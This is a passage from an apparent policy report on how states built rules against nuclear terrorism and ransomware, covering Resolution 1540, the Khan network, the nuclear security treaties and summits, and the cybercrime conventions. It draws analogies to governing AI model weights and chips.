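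The best argument for Resolution 1540 was the exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear smuggling network, which happened while Council members were discussing the resolution. Khan, the metallurgist who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, had for years sold the technology through companies and middlemen to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003, officials intercepted the German-owned ship BBC China on its way to Libya with parts, made in a Malaysian factory, for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

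The Malaysian company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the police found it had broken no law. A treaty between governments had not prevented the trade, because much of it ran through private firms in countries whose laws didn't cover it. On 11 February, Bush described the network's exposure in a speech and said the Security Council should pass his proposal quickly.

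Bush had asked for the resolution before the public knew about the network, so the scandal did not start the process. But American and British intelligence had been tracking Khan, and the case may already have influenced their governments' proposals. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, attributes the resolution to the shocks of the 2001 attacks and the exposure of Khan's activities. Datan also cites reports that al-Qaeda was seeking the weapons it covers. The discovery of Khan's smuggling network gave the final push, when no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon and the anthrax letters were more than two years old.

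Governments can therefore accept a duty to legislate without a new massacre if someone shows them a specific gap in the law. For AI, the discovery of a dealer selling stolen model weights to armed groups, or a broker helping those groups bypass companies' safeguards, might reveal such a gap.

### Seven months of bargaining

The United States and Britain drafted Resolution 1540 first and then brought in France, Russia and China. According to Datan's account of the drafts, the text of 16 December 2003 did not invoke Chapter VII for the duties on national laws and controls. Three days later it did, and by January Chapter VII covered every operative paragraph.

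The early drafts also called on states to "interdict", if necessary, shipments that would contribute to the spread of these weapons. The word recalled the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that the United States had organised in 2003 to stop and search suspicious cargo. By 24 March 2004 the draft called only for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". China was the last permanent member to agree, and only after "interdict" was removed.

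The sponsors then showed the draft to the ten elected members of the Council and revised it three times in about a month. They added references to disarmament, which Datan suspects the Americans and British had held back as something to concede. The Council held an open debate on 22 April, which was unusual for a draft resolution, and more than 30 states outside the Council spoke.

Pakistan held out longest, according to Dawn's *UN asks states to restrict WMDs* (2004). Its ambassador welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble because it made clear that the resolution would not apply to past events. He did not mention Khan, whom his government had just pardoned, but that assurance must have made it easier for Pakistan to vote yes. He also said Pakistan would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites. All fifteen members voted in favour on 28 April 2004.

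### What the resolution requires

Paragraphs 1 to 3 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* contain the main duties. Under paragraph 1, states must not give any support to non-state actors that try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.

Paragraph 2 requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid any non-state actor from doing these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. The biological and chemical weapons conventions already required their parties to pass such bans. The resolution extended the duty to every state and to nuclear weapons.

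Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 imposes the most demanding duties, which are input controls. States must keep account of weapons and related materials, guard them, police their borders and control exports. Their export rules must cover goods in transit, the financing and transport of exports, and the end user. These duties apply whoever owns the items, so a government must also secure its own stocks, though the resolution does not require it to reduce them.

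Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that, under a footnote in Resolution 1540, even an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without a government's permission can count as a non-state actor. The same footnote limits "related materials" to materials, equipment and technology that treaties, arrangements between states or national control lists already cover. The resolution does not mention AI models, and proposals to extend it to AI aim to close that gap.

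In the railway-station case, the attackers would have broken the law in any country that had carried out paragraph 2. Paragraph 3 might have made it harder for them to buy a pathogen. Neither paragraph would have stopped a company from publishing the model that advised them, unless a control list already covered the model.

Under paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540, none of the resolution's duties conflicts with or alters states' rights and obligations under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the treaties' inspection agencies. The five permanent members could keep the nuclear weapons that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows them. India and Pakistan, which had not joined that treaty, did not have to. The drafters thus took care that nobody could read the resolution as a limit on states' own capabilities.

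The word "appropriate" also left governments wide discretion. The Council did not specify the length of prison sentences or the height of laboratory fences. It only called on states to report to the new monitoring committee, which it set up for two years.

### Fifteen states legislating for the world

Many governments shared the aim but disliked the method. A state can refuse to join a treaty, bargain over its wording or, in most cases, withdraw later, but it can do none of these things when a Council on which it has no seat adopts a general rule. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst report that India's representative asked in the open debate, "But who will monitor the monitors?" India warned that the Council was taking on legislative powers that would upset its balance with the General Assembly.

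Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 but said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). Its ambassador argued that a body of 15 states was not representative, and that it could never enforce the disarmament promises of its five permanent members because they had nuclear weapons and a veto. He hoped that states would soon negotiate treaties to replace the resolution.

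Some supporters accepted that the Council was legislating. Spain's ambassador said it was "legislating for the entire international community" and welcomed the consensus for that reason. Algeria wanted a treaty too, but thought the Council had to act "on an exceptional basis" while no binding rules existed. The Philippines said the danger should outweigh "legal niceties".

Spain and Germany also replied that each state would write its own laws under the resolution. Britain insisted that the duties applied equally to the permanent members, and that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. The point about enforcement mattered because the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq the year before, claiming the authority of earlier Council resolutions. Brazil still saw no need to put the whole text under Chapter VII.

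These replies show why a rule was urgent and why this one was mild, but they don't settle whether the Charter lets the Council make general law. Supporters can point out that the Charter lets the Council decide what threatens the peace. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat the resolution as valid unless a court with jurisdiction rules otherwise, and no court has done so. The Council legislated again in 2014 despite the objection. Thousands of foreigners were travelling to Syria and Iraq to join Islamic State, and the Council required every state to make such travel a crime.

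Pakistan's complaint about inequality is harder to answer. The rules were formally the same for every state, as Britain said, but a nuclear power gives up very little by promising to keep nuclear weapons away from private groups, which it already had strong reasons to do. A Council decision after an AI-assisted attack could draw the same objection if the states with the strongest models ordered everyone else to control theirs.

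### What states have done since 2004

The Security Council set up the 1540 Committee for two years, but the committee will have existed for 28 years when its present mandate ends. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* lists extensions in 2006, 2008 and 2011. The Council extended the mandate again in 2022, and it now runs until 30 November 2032, according to *S/RES/2663*, a page by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council.

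By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent the Council a first report. These reports do not show whether a government can enforce the rules in practice, for example whether its customs officers can recognise a centrifuge part.

The committee therefore keeps a matrix for each state, a long form that lists the measures the resolution calls for, and reviews the results every few years. Its 2022 review put implementation worldwide at 56%, about 6% higher than in 2016. The Stimson Center explains that this is the share of the form's fields that are filled in, and does not show how well the measures work. Laws that nobody enforces could therefore give a country a high score. A small state with no laboratories, reactors or chemical plants could pose little danger despite a low score, although smugglers might still use its ports or banks.

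The 2016 review found that many states still had gaps in securing materials. According to a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, cited by the Stimson Center, lawyers, accountants and other professionals who help arrange trade in sensitive goods often escape regulation. Some governments want to comply but lack the staff or money. The committee's chairman counted 33 requests for help from 24 states in a report on 2024 and early 2025. The committee's system for matching such requests with donors has worked poorly.

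Export controls have spread slowly even in the region where Khan's network had its factory. Malaysia passed a comprehensive law on trade in strategic goods only in 2010, six years after Resolution 1540. By 2026, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had such legislation, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Council can create a duty quickly, but governments still have to draft the law and train and pay inspectors, and many have more urgent problems.

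No terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon since 2004, but Resolution 1540 accounts for only a small part of this, because such weapons are very hard to get and other programmes were also securing materials at the time. Islamic State made and used crude chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria in the 2010s, on territory where neither government could enforce its laws. The resolution works through governments, so it is weakest where a government has lost control.

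### The deadlock

The committee decides by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can hold up its work. By August 2025, it still had not agreed on a work programme for that year, and several posts in its group of experts were empty. At a briefing that month, the United States accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training events and conferences, particularly those sponsored by Western countries or dealing with subjects such as synthetic pathogens. It also accused China of blocking the work programme to promote what the United States called a false account of how export controls affect trade.

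According to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, Russia replied that the committee must keep strictly to its mandate and not become a pretext for interfering in countries' internal affairs. China denied the charge of obstruction and argued that export controls should not keep developing countries from peaceful technology. Both arguments date back to 2004, when China wanted guarantees for peaceful trade and many governments feared coercion. Russia also objected to bringing "digital development and information security" into the committee's work. A proposal that the committee take up AI would probably meet the same objection, although Algeria's delegate at the same briefing named AI among the technologies that had worsened the threat.

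In early 2026 the committee adopted its stalled work programme, which runs to the end of January 2027, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). By March, 157 states had named an official as a contact point. The committee has also published its first technical guide on export controls, which is voluntary. Its next full review is due by December 2027. But only six of the nine experts were in post in March, and the United States and Russia still disagreed over how tightly the committee should control the experts.

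The committee also had no chair, because the Council had not agreed on chairs for any of its committees in 2026. Britain submitted the work programme, and the United States gave the annual briefing in March as that month's president of the Council. The disagreement apparently began when the United States opposed Colombia's bid to lead the Haiti sanctions committee, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*. It then became part of a larger dispute over Iran.

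In 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure from the 2015 nuclear deal that was meant to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China say the step was invalid. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, thinks Russia is holding up the appointment of committee chairs in retaliation, with China's implicit support. Russia's ambassador accuses Western members of clinging to outdated sanctions. In August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 called the delay the longest of its kind in the Council's history, as Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. The committees still had no chairs in mid-September.

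On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the work of the experts who monitor the Iran sanctions. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions were still "binding on each and every UN member state", according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Russia and China maintain that the sanctions ended in October 2025. By contrast, every Council member still accepts that Resolution 1540 binds them. But the five permanent members spent months bargaining over its text in 2004, even though none of them opposed its aim, and in 2026 they could not agree on who should chair a meeting.

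## What did the fear of nuclear terrorism produce without an attack?

The five permanent members of the Security Council could not agree on committee chairs in 2026, but they had spent much of the previous two decades cooperating against nuclear terrorism. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so governments were acting on fear of an attack. They wrote one new treaty, strengthened another and held four summits at which national leaders promised to secure or give up dangerous material.

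### Why rivals agreed

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile materials. Making highly enriched uranium takes an enrichment plant, and making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to process its spent fuel. So far only states have made either. A terrorist group would have to steal the material, buy it from a thief or get it from a government. The world has roughly 1,800 tonnes, nearly all of it under state control. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, as about enough for a bomb.

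Every nuclear state already had reasons to guard its nuclear stockpile, and a government that lost part of it would come under suspicion if a nuclear bomb went off anywhere. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring nuclear weapons was a religious duty, and both the Russian and US governments were his enemies. An attack would also do damage far beyond its target. The Arms Control Association's *A Convention on Nuclear Security* recalls that Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, warned in 2005 that a nuclear terrorist attack would push tens of millions of people into dire poverty. Governments could act on their shared interest in preventing an attack without giving up any warheads.

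### Seven years over states' own weapons

Russia proposed a treaty against nuclear terrorism in 1998, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee Adopts Draft Nuclear Terrorism Convention* (2005). The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, whose final text is in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2005), makes it a crime to possess radioactive material, or to make or possess a device, with the intent to kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage. "Device" covers both a nuclear bomb and a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. It is also a crime to use either kind of bomb, to damage a reactor in a way that risks releasing radioactive material, or to make a credible threat to do such things.

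Each party must write these offences into its own law and must prosecute or extradite suspects, as under the hijacking treaties. It must also prohibit illegal activities by groups that "knowingly provide technical assistance or information" for such an attack. A similar clause on biological weapons might not cover the company in the railway-station case, because it published its model without knowing who would use it.

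Governments agreed on most of this early but disagreed about how the treaty should treat armed forces. The draft exempted the activities of armed forces, which other international law governs. A United Nations draft from the General Assembly's 1998–99 session already contained the preamble wording on this exemption that states adopted in 2005. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Convention on the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*, many states without nuclear weapons feared that the exemption would make it look lawful for nuclear powers to use their weapons. Pakistan wanted the treaty to cover the acts of states, and Cuba wanted it to cover troops. Most delegations replied that a criminal-law treaty deals with individuals.

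An added paragraph helped settle the matter by specifying that the convention does not address "the legality of the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons by States". Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and the United States then withdrew their remaining amendments. Albert Hoffman of South Africa, who coordinated the talks, told a United Nations press briefing that delegations had found the necessary flexibility over the previous couple of days. According to Applegarth's *UN Adopts Nuclear Terrorism Convention*, states also left out a definition of terrorism.

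The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 13 April 2005. India's ambassador called this "the optimal approach to international law-making", according to the United Nations record of the meeting. India had objected to how the Security Council made rules in Resolution 1540, although that resolution took seven months and the convention took seven years.

The convention took effect in July 2007, after 22 states had joined. China joined in 2010 and the United States in 2015, after Congress included the necessary criminal provisions in a surveillance act. The convention now has 127 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea are not among them, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

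States kept arguing over the exemption for armed forces after the vote. Iran's representative said it would protect military activities even if they amounted to nuclear terrorism. When Cuba joined in 2009, it declared that the treaty does apply to one state's forces acting against another outside an armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*. In March 2022, Russian troops fired on and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Both countries were parties to the treaty, which Russia had proposed, but it does not govern what armies do in war.

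Pakistan's ambassador also told the Assembly that terrorists were more likely to get biological or chemical weapons than nuclear ones, and he asked for better verification of the bans on both. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had abandoned verification talks less than four years earlier. Governments found it easier to agree about the weapon terrorists were least likely to get, which suggests the size of the risk mattered less than the burden a rule would place on them.

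### Guarding material at home

In *Countering Nuclear Terrorism*, Joyner (2007) thought that the new convention's success would depend on how well governments secured fissile material in their own facilities. The convention obliges them only to "make every effort" to adopt appropriate measures to protect that material.

An older treaty, the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, opened for signature in 1980. It set security requirements for civilian nuclear material in international transport but not in domestic storage. In July 2005, the parties adopted an amendment to close this gap.

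The *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 2009, requires each party to protect civilian nuclear material and facilities on its territory from theft and sabotage, search quickly for missing material, and limit the radiation released by any sabotage. Each party must have a law governing this protection and an authority responsible for it, and must apply twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". These include licensing, state inspections with effective penalties, and keeping the security regulator independent of officials who promote nuclear power. The amendment also adds smuggling and sabotage to the crimes that parties must punish.

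These duties make the amended convention a binding input control that is more detailed than Resolution 1540. But nobody outside a country checks whether it complies. Responsibility for protection "rests entirely with" each state, and the IAEA sends advisers only when a government asks for them.

The convention also excludes material for military purposes, which makes up more than four fifths of the world's stock. The excluded sites are not always well guarded. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. The United States punished the contractor and tightened its security, but the amendment would not have required either step even if it had been in force.

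The amendment could take effect only after two thirds of the convention's parties had accepted it. Nicaragua became the 102nd of 152 parties to do so on 8 April 2016, and the amendment took effect a month later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016). "It has taken us nearly 11 years to get here," said Yukiya Amano, then the head of the IAEA. By 2025, 138 of the convention's 165 parties had joined the amendment, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*. The parties will hold their second review conference in April 2027.

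### Pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He invited leaders to Washington in 2010, and they met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. About 50 countries took part. India, Pakistan and Israel attended, although they had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The organisers did not invite Iran or North Korea.

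The joint communiqués were vague and not binding, since everyone had to agree on them. Individual countries made more useful promises, which diplomats called "house gifts". Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium before the next summit, and sent the last of it to Russia in March 2012. Leaders knew they would have to report on their promises in front of one another two years later.

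Groups of countries also made joint commitments, known as "gift baskets", which did not need every country's approval. In 2014, 35 governments promised to build the IAEA's security guidelines into their national rules and to invite outside reviews. Russia did not sign. The group later had the IAEA circulate the text so that other countries could join.

In 2016 Obama said that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for about 150 bombs. That is about 0.2% of the world's stock, but much of it had been at civilian sites such as research reactors, where theft would have been easier than at a weapons depot. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 to 24 between 2012 and 2016, according to the Nuclear Security Index, a regular ranking of national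 safeguards.

The United States had been taking back such uranium since the 1990s, so the summits probably sped up removals rather than starting them. The summits may also have moved governments to accept binding rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists 13 countries that promised in Seoul to ratify the nuclear terrorism convention. Eleven have since done so, most within four years, and Malaysia and the Philippines have not. Some of the eleven would surely have ratified anyway, and countries that were already close to ratifying had the most reason to promise it.

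### What lapsed afterwards

Russia has the world's largest stock of fissile material. After it annexed Crimea in March 2014, Western countries imposed sanctions, and late that year Russia told the organisers that it would not attend the 2016 summit. It argued that the IAEA should lead work on nuclear security, rather than a group whose agenda the hosts controlled. Around the same time, it ended most of the joint work with the United States that had guarded material inside Russia since the Soviet Union collapsed.

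The 2016 Nuclear Security Summit was the last. A contact group of officials still meets, and the IAEA holds ministerial conferences, but neither brings national leaders together to review their earlier promises. The Nuclear Security Index reported in 2023, for the first time, that security conditions were getting worse in dozens of countries. Several governments were also adding to their stocks of weapons-usable nuclear material.

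The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism also depended on relations between Washington and Moscow. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin founded it in July 2006, and it grew to 89 countries. It was a voluntary partnership without a treaty, in which police, scientists and customs officers practised detecting smuggled material and responding to an attack. The United States and Russia chaired it jointly, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it suspended its official work indefinitely.

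The treaties have lasted better. Russia remains a party to both, and seven more countries joined the nuclear terrorism convention between 2023 and 2025. But when each state supervises its own compliance, the protection a treaty requires can get worse while the treaty stays in force.

### Did 11 September 2001 speed things up?

The attacks of 11 September 2001 did not involve nuclear material, but they made governments believe that terrorists wanted to kill thousands. In 2002, the IAEA adopted its first plan against nuclear terrorism and opened a fund for voluntary contributions, and the G8 group of large economies promised up to $20 billion over ten years, mostly to secure weapons and materials in Russia. Between 2002 and 2016, the IAEA trained more than 19,000 people from over 120 countries in nuclear security.

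The effect on binding rules was smaller. According to *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, states began calling for stronger physical protection rules in 1999, and experts recommended an amendment in May 2001. States then took another four years to agree on the amendment and almost eleven more to ratify it. The nuclear terrorism convention was already deadlocked before the September 11 attacks. The attacks did not change what nuclear powers wanted for their own armies, and the deadlock lasted another three and a half years.

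Annan's call for agreement in March 2005 and the UN summit due that September probably did more to finish the text. The American delegate noted that it was the first counter-terrorism convention the Assembly had adopted since the September 11 attacks, which also shows how little the shock of those attacks had done to produce treaties there.

It is hard to know how much these measures reduced the danger. Between 1995 and 2016, states reported 2,899 incidents to the IAEA's database of lost, stolen or smuggled material. Most involved material that nobody could make into a bomb, but police in Georgia and Moldova have seized small amounts of highly enriched uranium. The clearest gain came from removing uranium from some sites, since it can no longer be stolen from them.

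### Fissile material and AI chips

Model weights are much harder to guard than uranium. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and the thief can duplicate the stolen copy a million times. Nuclear inspectors can check for missing material by weighing what is there and comparing the result with the records, but no such method can show how many copies of a model exist.

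Advanced AI chips are more like fissile material because they are physical objects with few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the nuclear precedent when they propose that states track where these chips are. A small group of governments could start a register without waiting for the whole world, much as the summits went ahead without every country.

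But companies have bought millions of these chips and use them for everything from medical research to advertising, whereas highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, and less enriched fuel can replace it in most research reactors. Countries could therefore give up the uranium and keep their reactors running, but a company that gave up its advanced chips would have no equal substitute. Because running a model takes far less compute than training it, a register might reveal who was building a powerful model but would probably miss a small group using a downloaded copy.

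No international agency keeps track of AI chips, either. The IAEA was founded in 1957, so its inspectors had decades of practice in accounting for nuclear material before the summits began. States could create a similar agency for AI, but it would face a problem that the nuclear treaties avoided. Governments agreed to protect civilian uranium because they could set military uranium aside, but the same chips can train both civilian and military models. Excluding military chips would leave a large loophole, and including them would mean opening military data centres to outsiders.

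## How have states responded to ransomware and attacks on infrastructure?

Fear of nuclear terrorism led governments to act before any attack, but with ransomware they are responding to attacks that hit companies, hospitals and public offices every day. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and offer to sell the key, and many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which can cross borders without a bank.

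In a ransomware operation, a core group writes the software and handles the ransom, while outsiders called affiliates break into networks and keep most of the money. Many core groups work from Russia and neighbouring countries. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and Russian authorities have seldom prosecuted people who attack only foreigners. Several gangs wrote software that shuts itself off on computers set to Russian, probably to keep the authorities from turning against them.

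### Fuel, hospitals and a national emergency

On 7 May 2021 a gang called DarkSide encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company itself shut down the pipeline, fearing that the attackers could reach its controls, and restarted it five days later. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the FBI later recovered roughly half of it.

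A week after the Colonial attack, another gang, Conti, encrypted most of the computers of Ireland's public health service. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled appointments. The government refused to pay, and the gang handed over the decryption key for free, but full recovery took four months. In April 2022 Conti disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and on 8 May the new president declared a national emergency.

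The costliest attack on a health system came in February 2024, when criminals locked the computers of Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner paid a $22 million ransom, but one of the criminals' affiliates, who had not received his share, still held the stolen data. The attack exposed the records of about 190 million people.

No deaths are known to have resulted from the Colonial attack. The evidence that attacks on hospitals have led to deaths is stronger, but it is mainly statistical. Apart from the London death that a hospital trust linked to an attack, individual cases have been hard to prove. In Alabama, a mother sued the hospital where she gave birth during a 2019 attack, saying that staff missed warning signs because screens at the nurses' station were down. Her baby died nine months after the birth, and the hospital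 denied responsibility.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, who estimated the deaths among Medicare patients, found the harm among people already in hospital when an attack began. About three in a hundred such patients would normally die there, and during an attack about four did. A doctor could not tell whether the attack had caused a particular patient's death.

### The American response at home

Before the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US Transportation Security Administration, which also oversees pipelines, had issued only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipeline operators. Three weeks after the attack, it ordered operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. In July 2021 it required specific protections against ransomware, using its power to issue urgent directives without public consultation. Operators complained that the measures suited office computers better than pipelines,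 and the agency rewrote them in 2022. It did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

The US government set voluntary cybersecurity goals for hospitals in January 2024 and proposed stricter, binding rules at the end of that year, although attacks on hospitals had probably already killed dozens of people. By contrast, it issued binding orders to pipeline operators within weeks of an attack that caused a fuel shortage. Millions of drivers noticed the shortage, and an agency with emergency authority could issue the orders on its own.

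Congress took longer, passing an incident reporting law in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns after Colonial and SolarWinds, a spying operation that the United States blamed on Russia. Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA, the agency that never finished the fertiliser rule, has issued detailed regulations.

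In April 2024, CISA proposed a cyber reporting rule that would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and less paperwork. CISA missed its legal deadline in October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House a year later. The rule was still there on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), so only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA at that point.

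The government also went after the gangs' money and computers. In September 2021 the Treasury sanctioned SUEX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had handled ransom payments. The FBI secretly entered the Hive gang's network and gave its victims decryption keys before shutting the network down in January 2023. A year later, police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active gang, but LockBit had a new site running within days. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Police operations probably contributed, but more victims were also refusing to pay.

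The White House now wants businesses to help deter cybercrime. In September 2026, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a private-sector hacking programme and said that such help would benefit all Americans, according to *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (Geller, 2026).

### A pledge on ransoms

In October 2021 the White House hosted an online meeting of more than 30 countries that started the Counter Ransomware Initiative. ITPro's *30 countries announce crackdown on ransomware payments* reported that Russia and China were absent. By its fifth summit, in Singapore in October 2025, the initiative had 74 members, including organisations such as Interpol, and they promised to deny ransomware criminals safe haven, according to the Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025).

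The Counter Ransomware Initiative's best-known product is a 2023 statement that institutions under national government authority "should not pay ransomware extortion demands". Cybersecurity Dive reported that all 50 members at the time endorsed it, while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Outcomes from the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2023) says nearly all the governments did. The statement is not binding and leaves private companies free to pay, so Colonial and Change Healthcare's owner could both have paid under it. American officials had considered a general ban on payments and decided against one. A ban would cut the gangs' income if victims obeyed it, but in the meantime a hospital that could not restore its records would have to break the law or go without them.

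### The REvil arrests

The initiative's main weakness is that it cannot reach criminals in countries that don't take part, so the United States also dealt with Russia directly. At a summit in Geneva in June 2021, President Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. Two weeks later a Russian-speaking gang called REvil broke into software made by the American company Kaseya and infected up to 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin and asked him to act, and officials from the two countries began exchanging information about suspects.

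On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had arrested 14 alleged members of REvil at the request of the United States. An American official said one of the men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia had by then massed troops on Ukraine's border, and some observers thought the arrests were meant to show Washington what it would lose in a confrontation. Russia invaded six weeks later, and in April a Russian official said that the United States had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity.

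Russian courts convicted eight of the men of offences involving stolen card data and malicious software. Four received prison terms of up to six years in 2024, and the other four were released in 2025 because they had already served their time. By contrast, Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian affiliate of REvil, when he crossed the border in October 2021. Poland extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. Russia could act against the gang when it wanted to, but its cooperation depended on its relations with Washington.

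The Security Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024 but made no decision. The head of the World Health Organization told members that such attacks could be a matter of life and death. The United States accused Russia of sheltering the criminals, and Russia questioned whether the subject belonged in the Council. UN members had already agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but that norm is voluntary.

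### Two cybercrime treaties

The main binding treaty on cybercrime is older than modern ransomware. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, in November 2001 after four years of negotiation. It took effect in 2004. According to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, each party must make certain acts crimes under its own law, including breaking into computers and damaging data. Parties must also be able to preserve electronic evidence quickly and help one another's investigators.

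States outside Europe can join the convention, which had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia never joined. It objected above all to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if someone legally entitled to disclose the data consents.

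Russia had wanted a UN cybercrime treaty since about 2010 and circulated a draft in 2017. In December 2019, 17 months before the Colonial Pipeline attack, the General Assembly voted to set up a negotiating committee, although the United States and the European Union opposed it. Ransomware gave the negotiators more to discuss, but the treaty grew out of an older dispute over who should write the rules. States adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus in December 2024.

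The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 states signed it, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States did not sign and told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway all signed within three days in September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

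States have been much slower to ratify the UN convention against cybercrime than to sign it. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) counted 95 signatures and three ratifications in early November. Vietnam, Qatar and Azerbaijan have ratified it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026). ABC Color's *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU* (2026) reported on 2 December that Nicaragua's parliament had approved the convention unanimously. Nicaragua will become the fourth party once it notifies the UN. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification.

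The convention could help in ordinary cases. A request for evidence from another country can take months or years, while a criminal can delete the data in seconds. Parties will be able to ask each other to preserve data immediately, through contact points that work day and night. If a state refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors when the other state asks. Russia has signed and would have this duty once it ratified, but the Lockerbie dispute showed that such a duty achieves little when the other state distrusts the prosecutors. Human rights groups worry that governments could use the convention against their critics. It also lets governments request evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison, and some punish their critics that severely.

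Both treaties mostly criminalise what people do with computers, not the tools they use. They make it a crime to produce or sell a program designed mainly for hacking, but only if the person intends it to be used for a crime, and they protect authorised security testing. A company that published an AI model capable of finding flaws in software would normally break neither treaty, even if many criminals later used it.

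### The attempt to control intrusion software

Governments once tried to regulate hacking tools directly. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and promise to control their export. The lists are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own law. In December 2013, after journalists and activists showed that European firms were selling surveillance software to repressive governments, the group added tools for "intrusion software" to its lists.

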